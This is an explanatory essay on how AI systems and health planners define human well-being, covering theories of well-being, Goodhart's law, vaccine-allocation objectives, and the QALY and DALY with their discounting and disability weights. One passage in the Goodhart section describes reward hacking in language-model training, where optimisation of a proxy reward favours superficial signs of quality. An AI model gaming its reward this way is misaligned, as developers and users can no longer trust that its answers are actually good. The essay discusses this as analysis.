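# When an AI Defines Human Flourishing: Health, Reproduction and Mortality as Things to Optimise

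## What it means for an AI to define a good human life

Any artificial intelligence (AI) system that ranks patients for donor organs, plans a vaccination campaign or advises somebody on having a child works from some definition of what is good for people. Sometimes an engineer has written that definition as a formula. In the language models behind chat assistants, the definition is largely a by-product of training, and nobody has written it down in full. Philosophers and economists argued about what makes a life go well long before such systems existed, and much of the present dispute reuses their arguments.

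Suppose a health ministry tells an AI system to improve the population's health. The system needs a measure to optimise, and it could reasonably choose from several that rank countries differently. The OECD's *Indicator overview*, which compares health across mostly rich countries, puts life expectancy at 84.1 years in Japan, 78.4 in the United States and 77.5 in Colombia. People's ratings of their own health reverse that order, with 13.5% of Japanese people aged 15 or over calling their health bad or very bad, against 3.4% of Americans and 1.3% of Colombians. Culture, age structure and survey design all affect these ratings, so the gaps don't reflect differences in health alone. Measures also conflict when comparing the sexes. Women in OECD countries live longer than men but spend more years in poor health after the age of 60 (6.3 against 5.0), so either sex could defensibly be called healthier.

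### Theories of well-being

In philosophy, well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral goodness. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. Health may well be part of well-being, but it is not plausibly all of it. Philosophers also separate what is good in itself from what is good only as a means. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the standard example of a means, wealth. Hospital beds and doctors per head, which governments often count, are also means. Many writers on AI prefer the word "flourishing", a broad term for well-being that covers health, relationships, meaning, character and so on.

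Derek Parfit sorted the theories into three families in 1984, and most introductions still follow him. (*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* is a dissent: *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive map.)

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a good meal benefits the diner exactly as much as she enjoys it. Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. One objection is that, by this measure, a long enough life as a barely sentient oyster feeling very faint pleasure would be better than eighty years of a fulfilling human life, and a program that multiplied duration by intensity would choose it. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill replied that pleasures also differ in quality, which makes it hard to say whether he was still a hedonist. A better-known objection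 is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that would give you whatever experiences you most value for the rest of your life, without your knowing it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, suggesting that philosophers now dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one case.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Somebody who wants to write a great novel wants the novel itself, and the experience machine would give her only the experience of writing it. Economists also had a practical reason to adopt this view. Pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices reveal preferences, which an analyst can rank and even price. The theory has trouble with desires that hardly seem worth having. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire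 for another dose every morning, with real suffering for anyone who goes without. Taking it produces many satisfied desires, so a theory that adds these up counts it as a benefit. The same objection applies to a platform that counts every click as a satisfied desire. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by asking what the person would want if she were fully informed. A test of the second reply is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

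Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people in their own right. A man whose friends only pretend to like him is missing something, even if he never finds out. Critics often call this view élitist, since it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Hybrid theorists answer part of this complaint by counting the items on the list only where the person enjoys or wants them. Aristotelian perfectionism is a kind of objective-list theory on which things belong on the list because they perfect human nature. Aristotle thought that using reason is the characteristic activity of human beings, so living well means using it well, in accordance with the virtues. Critics object that someone could excel as a human being and still have a life that is bad for him.

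These differences affect medical decisions. Suppose a woman of 74 has a failing heart valve and tires easily, but is content. Her surgeon offers an operation that would probably give her several more active years after some painful months. She understands the offer and declines. A hedonist would favour surgery if the extra years would be pleasant enough to outweigh the pain, whatever she thinks of the operation. A desire theorist would say that her refusal more or less settles what is best for her, provided it fits what she wants for her life as a whole. An objective-list theorist who counts health as a good would say she is giving up something of real value, but would weigh that against her autonomy if the list includes it too. A perfectionist would ask which of her capacities the operation would restore, and might not be much troubled by tiredness that left her thinking and friendships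 intact.

People like her are probably common. In a 17-country survey reported in the OECD's *Self-rated health*, 65% of primary-care patients aged 45 or over with chronic conditions called their health good or better, compared with 91% of those without such conditions. A system that reads only diagnoses would miss how people rate their health, and it would also miss whether they are content with their lives, which is a separate matter.

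Judging that an operation is best for a patient does not give anyone permission to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can hold a highly élitist theory of well-being and still reject all paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good without their consent.

### From a theory to a number

A machine cannot optimise a theory of well-being directly, so someone has to pick a metric, a quantity used to judge how things are going. A welfare metric stands for how well people are doing, as the infant mortality rate often does. Nearly every welfare metric is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what people care about, because well-being itself cannot be measured directly. Hedonists would naturally collect reports of how people feel, and desire theorists would look at choices. Objective list theorists might use an index with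 several parts, such as the psychologist Martin Seligman's five elements (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment).

Optimisation is the search, among the available options, for the one that scores best on a chosen quantity, and that quantity is the objective function. If $A$ is the set of possible policies and $M(a)$ the score of policy $a$, the optimiser returns

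$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} M(a)$$

A feature of a policy affects the result only if it affects $M$ or the limits on $A$. If neither includes pain, a painful policy and a painless one with equal scores are interchangeable.

Buckner, Chowell and Springborn (2021), in *Dynamic prioritization of COVID-19 vaccines when social distancing is limited*, tested how an optimiser's objective changes who it vaccinates first. They divided the United States population into eight groups, by age and by whether people did essential work outside the home, and had the optimiser allocate scarce doses month by month. They kept the epidemic the same and changed only the objective. To minimise deaths in their base scenario, the optimiser gave doses first to essential workers, then to people aged 75 and over, then to those aged 60 to 74. When the objective was to minimise years of life lost, the 60 to 74 group moved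 up because they had longer left to live. To minimise infections, it put younger essential workers first, followed by older essential workers and schoolchildren. This plan led to substantially more deaths than the one that minimised deaths.

The same pattern appears in many other models. Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka (2024), in *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, reviewed 94 such studies. Of those that minimised deaths alone, 47 out of 70 put older or vulnerable people and health workers first; of those that minimised infections, 41 out of 48 put the young first. Deaths were an objective in 80 of the studies, but only six used quality- or disability-adjusted life years, which take account of people's health as well as how long they live. In *Time-varying optimization of COVID-19 vaccine prioritization*, a model with a Chinese pace of vaccination, the priority group after essential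 workers is people aged 15 to 39 if the aim is fewer infections and people aged 65 and over if it is fewer deaths. The algorithm in *Optimal vaccine allocation for COVID-19 in the Netherlands* (Miura, Leung and colleagues, 2021) finds a near-optimal allocation "given an intervention objective", so a person has to supply the objective before it can start.

"Efficiency" also has no content until someone names the outcome to be measured. What Works Growth's *Understanding efficiency and equity* describes economic efficiency as making the most of scarce resources, which means getting more of some outcome per unit of resource. A vaccination plan that prevents the most infections per dose can be inefficient if the aim is to prevent deaths. Le Grand's *Equity versus Efficiency* makes a similar point about social security, which may weaken incentives to work or save, though this makes it inefficient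 only on some interpretations of the term. Bromley (1990), in *The ideology of Efficiency*, denies that economic efficiency is an objective standard but accepts that an analyst can study policy choices objectively.

Optimisation can still be useful. In the model of Buckner and colleagues, the best plan for each outcome beat untargeted vaccination by 31 to 40% on that outcome, and every targeted plan improved all three outcomes at least somewhat. A health service that refused to choose an objective would lose those gains.

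### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target, so even a well-chosen proxy can fail. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four ways this can happen, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished in earlier work.

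The mildest failure is regressional, where the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts by height alone will get some tall people who cannot play. A statistician can correct for much of this by discounting the score. Extremal failure is harder to predict because the correlation holds over the usual range but breaks outside it. Lowering high blood pressure is good for patients, but a treatment that kept lowering it would eventually make them faint. Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy without affecting whatever connected it to the goal. Self-rated health predicts mortality well, as the OECD notes, but coaching people to answer "good" would not lengthen their lives. Adversarial failure happens when somebody with other aims games the measure. For example, a hospital judged by length of stay can send patients home too early, and some of them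 will come back through the emergency department.

The law applies whenever developers train a language model. They cannot write down the true objective, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) denotes $r^*(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, so they train on a proxy reward $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. Early in training, the proxy reward correlates with real quality. Stronger optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance on the stricter standard first rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy grew stronger.

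How badly optimising a proxy goes wrong depends on the proxy's errors. If $G$ is the true goal, $M$ the proxy and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them, then $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M \ge q]$ is the average true value of the options whose proxy score is at least $q$. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the effect of raising $q$ on this average depends on whether $G$ or $\xi$ has the heavier tail, meaning which produces extreme values more often. If it is $G$, the top scorers are mostly good and optimisation stays useful. As the tail of $\xi$ becomes the heavier one, high scores increasingly reflect measurement error, and further optimisation first becomes useless and then, in the worst regime, harmful. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to ask how large the errors can be among the best-scoring options, which nobody really knows for something like "a good life", rather than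 a reason to distrust all targets.

### How an AI comes to have a definition

An AI's definition of a good life is most visible when its designers set it as an objective. The vaccine models work this way, and so does the score that ranks most adults waiting for a donor liver in the UK. Critics can at least read such a definition, whatever its flaws.

Training can also give an AI a view of the good life, but one that is harder to inspect. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they favour. Developers may also write a "constitution", a set of principles against which the model criticises its own drafts, or train for character traits such as curiosity and honesty. The model becomes disposed to make judgements. A person can ask it whether to have a third child or accept a risky operation and get an answer that leans one way, although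 nobody specified a formula for it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, observe that preference methods do not technically favour any value system, and that the preferences they pick up need not match any fuller idea of flourishing.

A benchmark, a standard set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, is another way to define the good. Most safety benchmarks score failures such as falsehood or toxic language, but some researchers now score answers for their contribution to flourishing, using a rule that embodies a view of what flourishing is. The score affects a model only when a developer selects or trains models to raise it. The benchmark then serves as an objective function, and Goodhart's law applies to it. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by writers from machine learning in the online AI magazine The Gradient, recommends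 building such evaluations anyway. It surveys the research on well-being, finds no consensus, and concludes that people have always had to flourish without an agreed theory, so imperfect measures will do if their users remember that they are imperfect. The essay's own examples of metrics that went wrong, GDP and clicks, suggest that users easily forget this.

### Three questions and four positions

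Arguments about AI and human flourishing often conflate three questions: what is good for people, how well a given number measures it, and who may act on that number. Answering one does not settle the others. A surgeon might be right that an operation would be best for a woman with a failing heart valve, and have an excellent estimate of the years it would add, but still have no right to perform it without her consent.

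Four positions give different weight to these questions. Advocates of measurement hold that deaths and years of ill health are bad on almost any theory, and that anyone who declines to count and reduce them lets people die who could have lived. Critics reply that every welfare metric contains value judgements (claims about what is good, bad or owed that the facts alone do not settle) and that an algorithm makes those judgements harder to see and contest. Pluralists, including Laukkonen and colleagues, want AI to actively support flourishing while individuals and communities decide what flourishing means for them. A fourth group doubts that a machine could have legitimacy, the moral standing to make decisions that bind people, however accurate its judgements were.

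## The case for measuring health and maximising it

No health service can pay for everything that would help its patients, so money spent on one treatment is unavailable for another. A ministry that refuses to compare treatments still spends its budget, and some people die who would have lived if it had spent the money differently. People who want to measure health and maximise it start from this point, and their best evidence is how much more some treatments achieve than others for the same cost.

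In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) compares two ways to spend $40,000 on blindness. The money could train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or it could pay for surgery in Africa to cure more than 2,000 people of trachoma, an eye infection, at less than $20 each. Ord argues that if people matter equally, choosing the guide dog wastes about 99.95% of the good the money could have done.

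He admits that few real budgets cover both dogs in America and surgery in Africa. He gives HIV as a more realistic example, with estimates from a large 2006 compendium of health interventions in developing countries. Antiretroviral drugs achieved about 50 times as much per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. Preventing transmission from mother to child achieved about five times as much as the drugs, condoms about twice as much as preventing transmission, and education for high-risk groups about twice as much as condoms. Education achieved about 1,400 times as much per dollar as the surgery, although rich countries consider even the surgery worth its price.

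The compendium's 108 interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. (A DALY is roughly a lost year of healthy life.) Moving money from the median intervention to the best would do about 60 times as much good. These are only estimates, and anyone who picks from the top of a long list of estimates will pick some that are there by error, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Ord replies that even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better, there would still be a 150-fold gap between them. He also points to smallpox eradication, which cost about $1.5 billion in 2013 money and has saved more than 100 million lives, at under $15 each.

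Some people dislike this approach because it seems to put a price on life. Ord replies that they may be thinking of cost-benefit analysis, which values a benefit by what its recipient would pay for it and so favours the rich. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the budget as given and estimates only how much health it can buy.

Optimisers also argue that written rules make decisions easier to check. Without one, a doctor who quietly passes over older patients may never have to say so, and nobody can check whether she treats similar patients alike. Schroeder's *Value choices in summary measures of population health* quotes the health economist Alan Williams, who thought that ethical slogans had to become quantities before anyone could apply them consistently or see how well they were working. The DALY's history partly supports his view. Its designers published the weights they had given to different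 ages, then removed them after critics attacked them. But readers can overlook value judgements even in a published measure. Schroeder finds at least eight in the DALY, and most discussions of it mention four or fewer.

### How the QALY and the DALY work

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health-related quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. If an operation gives a patient ten years at 0.8 instead of ten years at 0.5, she gains 3 QALYs. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* traces the idea to a 1976 proposal by Zeckhauser and Shepard.

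The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures loss instead of gain. For each death, an analyst counts the years of life lost (YLL) against a standard life expectancy. For each illness, the analyst counts the years lived with disability (YLD), which is the time $t$ spent in that condition multiplied by a disability weight $w$ between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (equivalent to death):

$$\text{DALY} = \text{YLL} + \text{YLD}, \qquad \text{YLD} = w \times t$$

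Ord's example is a condition that makes somebody deaf for their last ten years and kills them five years early. If deafness has a weight of one third, the loss is $5 + 10 \times 0.333 = 8.33$ DALYs.

Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the method for the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, an international comparison of the health lost to different causes. He sorted disability into six classes and gave each a weight, from 0.096 for limited ability to do at least one activity in one area, such as work or recreation, to 0.92 for needing help to eat or use the toilet. Later rounds of the study weight conditions separately. Campbell (2025), in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*, gives the 2010 weights for tuberculosis as 0.331 without HIV and 0.399 with it, so ten years of the disease count as 3.31 or 3.99 DALYs.

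These weights come mostly from surveys, and they vary with how the question is asked. In a standard gamble, respondents say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. A forum post called *Disability Weights* gives the example of surgery that would restore full health but has a 20% chance of killing the patient. Anyone who would accept the surgery is treating the disability as more than 20% as bad as being dead. In a time trade-off, respondents say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. In a person trade-off, they compare groups, for instance by saying how many people would have to be cured of deafness to do as much good as saving one life. Schroeder explains that people's feelings about risk affect answers to the standard gamble, their attitudes to time affect answers to the time trade-off, and their views on fair distribution affect answers to the person trade-off.

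Researchers also have to choose whom to ask, because people often get used to a disability and come to rate it as less bad than outsiders do. In one of Schroeder's two cases, a newly blind person learns to do nearly everything without help, and so has good reason to revise her first, horrified estimate. In the other, a gifted violinist who loses some hearing and lowers his ambitions to a regional orchestra may be content, but he has still lost something.

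To calculate years of life lost, Murray used one standard life expectancy everywhere, based on Japanese women, who had the longest life expectancy then observed. He rejected estimates of how long each person would otherwise have lived, since they would make the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali count for less than the same death in Paris merely because Rwandans die younger. Similarly, the World Health Organization's *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs* explains that everyone in a given state of health gets the same weight, so paraplegia has the same weight in a city full of ramps and lifts as in a mountain village with neither.

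### Discounting and age weights

Murray's original DALY also discounted future health by 3% a year, so a healthy year ten years away counted 26% less than one today. Murray feared that without discounting, the present generation might have to make excessive sacrifices for later ones, since there will always be more future people to help.

This one number has a large effect on how much more a child's death counts than an adult's. Take a newborn who would have lived another 80 years and a 30-year-old who would have lived another 50. Without discounting, the newborn's death counts $80/50 = 1.6$ times as much. With continuous discounting at rate $r$, a loss of $L$ years becomes

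$$\int_0^L e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-rL}}{r}$$

With $r = 0.03$, the newborn's death counts as about 30.3 years lost and the adult's as about 25.9, so the ratio falls to about 1.17. The newborn's additional 30 years add little because they are all more than 50 years away and so are heavily discounted.

Suppose a health ministry can afford either a programme that saves 100 newborns or one that saves 130 people aged 30. Without discounting, the first saves 8,000 years of life and the second 6,500, so an optimiser would choose the newborns. Applying the discount rate changes the totals to about 3,030 and 3,370, so the same optimiser would choose the adults, even though the patients and programmes are the same.

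The original DALY also weighted years by age. A year lived at age $x$ counted in proportion to $x e^{-\beta x}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, this weight rises from zero at birth to a peak at 25, then declines. A year at age 5 or 70 counted about 45% as much as one at 25. Murray reasoned that because children and old people depend on adults, a society might care more about keeping those adults healthy. *A systematic review of studies that estimated the burden of chronic non-communicable rare diseases*, published later, adds that surveys had found a public preference for years lived by young adults. Applying the age weights on top of the discount rate lowers the ratio between the two deaths further, to about 1.12.

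The GBD study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 round. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* attributes this to simplicity, while the study's team, as Schroeder reports, said it wanted a strict measure of health. Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, think the team was responding to criticism. Later rounds have multiplied deaths at each age by the standard life expectancy, without either adjustment. The latest, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers 204 countries and territories.

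Practice outside the GBD is mixed. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3% discount rate but rejected age weights, on the grounds that children and older people should not count for less. Schroeder, citing a 2012 review, says that most burden studies other than the GBD apply a discount rate. Anyone who uses a DALY figure from outside the GBD therefore needs to check whether it is discounted or age-weighted, and a system that pools figures from several studies could be comparing deaths on different scales.

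### Which of these choices can be defended

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found both the age weights and the discounting unacceptable. More generally, they objected that measuring ill health and deciding where to spend money are separate tasks that need different information. A planner might reasonably want to know who is poor, or who has already had a lifetime of bad health, and the DALY total leaves this out. They argued that allocating resources to minimise the total is inequitable.

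Defenders can answer that people who publish a measure aren't responsible for every use of it. Schroeder compares such a measure with the floor area of a flat. A buyer who measures floor area doesn't assume that a square foot of cupboard is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen, but she does if she chooses by floor area alone. This is a good defence of the epidemiologists who publish DALY figures, but not of a team that makes the DALY an objective function, because that team is choosing by the DALY alone.

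Discounting future health benefits can rest on a forecast or on a moral view. Schroeder imagines one economist who discounts the benefits of a vaccine by 3% a year because good evidence suggests a 3% chance each year that a cheap cure will make it unnecessary. Another uses the same rate because she believes we owe more to people alive now. New evidence could correct the first economist, but the second is making a political claim, which is harder to settle. Another argument for discounting is that without it a planner could always do more good by waiting, and so would never spend anything. Schroeder points out that this argument may also depend on a moral premise, that we ought not to put off health spending for ever.

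The standard life expectancy is easier to defend for comparing countries than for allocating spending within one. Anand and Reddy argue that a planner choosing between disease programmes in Mozambique should use Mozambique's own figures, because the relevant loss is the years that people there would have gained. But using local figures to divide money between Mozambique and Japan would give each Japanese death more weight, which was Murray's worry about Kigali and Paris. Analysts probably have to accept different life tables for different tasks, although Anand and Reddy doubt that this removes the difficulty.

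Anand and Reddy also object to how the study treats women. The 1990 round assumed that women could expect to live 82.5 years and men 80, and treated the difference as biological. Since 2010 the study has used one figure for both, at first 86.0 years. If women would naturally live longer, a woman who dies at 40 loses more years than a man who dies at the same age, so a shared figure understates women's losses. The GBD team replied that the gap is narrowing, that medicine might one day close it, and that society has no reason to hope for less for men. The last reason, at least, is ethical. The effect is fairly small if the biological gap is 2.5 years (about 3% of the loss from a newborn girl's death), but Anand and Reddy believe the gap is larger.

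The philosopher Daniel Hausman challenges the disability weights. The GBD team says its recent weights measure amounts of health, so a survey can show how much healthier someone with a cold is than someone in bed with pneumonia. Hausman denies that health comes in amounts of this kind, and Schroeder finds him persuasive. If he is right, a weight can still record how bad people think a condition is, but that would be a valuation, and someone would have to defend it as one.

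Ord accepts many of these complaints. He thinks that reasonable changes to the method would alter most DALY figures by at most a factor of two. Since treatments often differ a hundredfold, he argues, a rough measure is good enough and the critics should help to improve it. This seems right for choosing between condoms and surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, but it fails when the options are close, as in the example of the newborns and the 30-year-olds, where the discount rate decided the result. Choices between individual patients are often close, and so are the choices left to a health service that has already funded the most cost-effective treatments. An optimiser still has to rank these options, and a contested weight may decide the order.

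### People who can gain less

When benefit is measured as health gained, saving someone counts for less if they have less health to gain. Esposito and Hassoun make this objection to the DALY. Suppose two people aged 40 have tuberculosis, and each would live another 40 years if cured. The first would be in full health. The second uses a wheelchair because of a permanent condition with a disability weight of 0.5. Curing the first averts 40 DALYs. Curing the second also prevents 40 years of life lost, but adds $0.5 \times 40 = 20$ years lived with disability, for a net gain of 20. With one course of treatment left, an optimiser would give it to the first person.

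The British philosopher John Harris made the best-known version of this complaint against QALYs in 1987 and called it "double jeopardy". The second patient already has the misfortune of a disability, and the calculation makes that misfortune a reason to let her die. Harris held that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to be saved, however long or healthy the life ahead. He objected to ranking patients by life expectancy for the same reason, so his view would also remove the newborns' advantage over the 30-year-olds.

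One reply is that a disability weight describes a condition, not the worth of the person who has it. It also gives disabled people a strong claim to treatment for the disability itself, since curing a condition with a weight of 0.5 averts half a DALY a year. Lowering the weights, perhaps by asking disabled people instead of the general public, would reduce the penalty in life-saving cases but also the credit for treating or preventing disability, so no single set of weights gives disabled people full credit in both.

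An analyst could avoid this by using weights only for treatments that improve health and giving full credit for every year of life saved. The GBD's method does something similar when it counts deaths, because it assumes that every year lost would have been a year of perfect health. Anand and Reddy think this is a mistake. They ask whether a wheelchair user who dies of tuberculosis at 40 can have lost more healthy life than he would have had. The assumption is odd as a description of lost health, but as a rule for deciding whom to save, it treats the two patients equally, which is what Harris wanted. The drawback is that a drug that gives people ten years in severe pain scores as well as one that gives them ten comfortable years.

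The objectors have prevailed in American law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, to use a cost-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what it covers. In 2024 the federal health department issued a wider rule that bars organisations it funds from denying people care, or giving them unequal access to it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. In England, by contrast, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which drugs to fund, relies on cost per QALY and discounts future health, normally at 3.5% a year. Since 2022 it has given extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with the most severe conditions, so it does not treat the unadjusted measure as a complete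 account of fairness.

### Whether the numbers count

All sides in these disputes assume that saving more people is better, other things being equal. The American philosopher John Taurek denied this in 1977. He imagined a drug that could save either one man who needs the whole supply or five people who need a fifth of it each. Taurek said that if he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin, giving each of the six an even chance. He reasoned that each person stands to lose only one life, and that the deaths of others would not make that loss any worse for them.

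Most philosophers who have replied to Taurek think the number of people saved matters. A common argument starts with a rescuer who can save only one of two people, where a coin toss seems fair. If a second person joins one side and a coin toss is still the right answer, her presence has made no difference to what the rescuer should do, and she could reasonably complain that her life was not taken into account. Taurek's defenders answer that it was, because the toss gave her an even chance of living. But in Ord's example, the same reasoning would mean tossing a coin between providing one guide dog and curing 2,000 people of blindness, which few people could accept. Ord still goes too far in saying that proponents of every ethical theory should agree with him, because proponents of Taurek's theory need not.

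Using DALYs to set priorities assumes that the number of people helped matters, and also that small losses to many people can add up to more than one person's death. Primary infertility, the inability of a couple to conceive a first child, had a weight of 0.011 in the 2010 round, so a death that takes away 50 years of life equals about 4,500 years of infertility. For a condition with a smaller weight, it would take more years to equal the death. Someone can believe in saving five lives before one and still reject this kind of addition. A planner could ignore any condition that causes a loss of less than, say, 0.1 DALYs a year. Cures for fungal toenails could then no longer outrank saving a life, but cures for enough cases just above the threshold still could.

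### When a treatment changes who is born

Campbell considers three reasons to minimise DALYs and finds that each faces problems when a policy affects who exists. The most natural reason is that fewer DALYs mean better health for particular people, but a policy can avert DALYs without doing this. During the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, infection in pregnancy caused some babies to be born with microcephaly, a condition in which the head is small and the brain underdeveloped, and health authorities advised couples to delay conception. A child conceived months later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different child, so the advice may have averted many DALYs without making any child healthier than that same child would otherwise have been.

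The second answer is that fewer DALYs bring the world closer to an ideal in which everyone lives a long life in full health. This answer works for Zika because it doesn't depend on which children exist, but it fails for infertility. Suppose treating a couple averts 5 DALYs for them, and they then have a child in a country where people live to 80 on average. Against the 86.6-year standard of the 2015 round, the child would be expected to die 6.6 years early, which adds 6.6 DALYs. The treatment therefore raises the total by 1.6 DALYs, although it benefits the parents and harms nobody. An optimiser that simply minimised this total would refuse to fund the treatment, and would reach the lowest future total if nobody were born.

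Campbell's third answer is to count the healthy years a policy adds, whether by extending lives or creating them. Infertility treatment then counts as a gain, as does anything else that increases the number of people with positive health. Enabling the birth of a child who lives 80 healthy years counts for twice as much as saving an adult with 40 healthy years left. Many people will find that hard to accept as an aim for a health service. But Campbell thinks this answer is the best of the three for judging threats that include human extinction, because only it plausibly captures why preventing extinction matters.

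## The case that welfare metrics conceal value judgements

An analyst who adds up DALYs has to decide whether an infertile couple's future child counts, and someone who reads only the total cannot tell what she decided. Critics of welfare metrics think judgements are hidden this way all the time. They argue that choosing what to measure and setting weights and cut-offs are all value judgements. They also argue that people who work with a number for long enough tend to start caring about the number itself.

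### Claims that mix facts and values

To test whether people with long commutes have lower well-being, researchers can measure stress hormones, record bad moods and ask commuters about their lives, but they first have to decide what well-being is. Psychologists usually measure it as a balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with life overall, or as good functioning, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. A psychologist who picks one of these has taken a position in moral philosophy, even if she picked it for a practical reason, such as a shorter questionnaire.

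The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls statements like this "mixed claims". A mixed claim is about a cause or a correlation, so evidence bears on it, but the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. Values also affect what scientists study and how they study it. A biologist may study malaria because it kills children, and may refuse to infect volunteers without their consent, but neither decision changes what she means by "bed nets prevent malaria". In a mixed claim, the value judgement is part of the meaning, so more data won't remove it.

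The choice of measure also limits what researchers can find. A psychologist who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can't identify someone who is doing well but complains constantly, and one who measures only emotions can't identify a tortured artist who is doing well and wholeheartedly endorses her life. Alexandrova imagines a strict Aristotelian who builds morality into a measure of well-being and then reports very low well-being among sociopaths.

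"The vaccine improved the nation's health" is a mixed claim, partly factual and partly evaluative, whereas "the vaccine reduced deaths" is hardly one at all. This is because "healthy" is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. People disagree about what health includes. In 1946 the World Health Organization defined it as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", which would make a lonely marathon runner unhealthy. A cardiologist would probably disagree, and no blood test could settle the disagreement. Officials who move from measuring deaths to measuring health, or from health to well-being, may not notice that they have added a value judgement.

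Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, thought in 1961 that social scientists could keep value judgements out of their work. He distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from estimating, which means reporting how far something has the features the ideal requires. He thought scientists should only estimate. Gruber, a psychologist, has argued that happiness isn't always good for people, because positive emotions can get in the way of problem-solving and social bonds. On Nagel's approach, she would say that *if* well-being means functioning well in many areas over a whole life, then happiness can reduce it.

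Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the definition of well-being that comes after the "if". Researchers could borrow the definition of the community they are studying, but its members disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself normative. They could report results for every theory of well-being, but there are too many (some traditions identify it with knowledge of God, others with a meditative state), so they would have to decide which to leave out. Or they could let philosophers or voters choose the definition, but similar decisions keep coming up during the research. A researcher who sees divorce only as a loss will measure shock and loneliness straight afterwards, while one who also sees it as a transformation will follow people for years. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists think attachment is crucial to a child's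 well-being partly because they know how institutions harmed orphans.

Nagel's proposal still has merit, because a paper that reports its result under three definitions of welfare is more useful than one that uses a single definition, even if none of the three includes the knowledge of God. But each result depends on its definition being right, and anyone who acts on a result has to accept that definition. For example, a health minister who funds a programme because it raises welfare as hedonism defines it is relying on hedonism.

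### Weights and cut-offs

People who agree on what to measure still have to combine the measurements. The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries on health, schooling and income. Write $H$, $E$ and $I$ for a country's scores, each between 0 and 1. Until 2010 the UN took the ordinary average, and since then it has used the geometric mean:

$$\frac{H+E+I}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt[3]{H \times E \times I}$$

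Suppose one country scores 0.5 for health and 0.9 for both schooling and income, and another scores 0.75 for all three. The old formula ranks the first country higher, by 0.767 to 0.75, while the new one ranks it lower, by 0.740 to 0.75. Under the old formula, extra income makes up for shorter lives at a constant rate, but under the new one, the worse a country's health already is, the more income it takes to make up for a further loss. Deciding which formula is fairer requires a judgement about how far money can compensate for dying early, which mathematics can't provide.

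Cut-offs raise the same problem. Economists who count the unemployed must decide who is out of work involuntarily, statisticians must decide which very premature babies were born alive, and the designers of a liver score must decide how many years of future survival to count. Such choices sometimes change the result a great deal, as the discount rate did in the choice between saving newborns and saving 30-year-olds. The usual defence is that many of them make little difference, and an analyst can check this by calculating the result under each option.

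### The open question argument

A government that banned motorcycles, mountaineering and butter would probably lower mortality. Somebody could accept that forecast and still sensibly ask whether the ban was good. If "good" meant "lowers mortality", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, so the two expressions don't mean the same thing. G. E. Moore made this argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) against every attempt to define goodness in terms of natural facts, such as facts about pleasure. He thought that, under any such definition, people could still sensibly ask whether something that met it was good.

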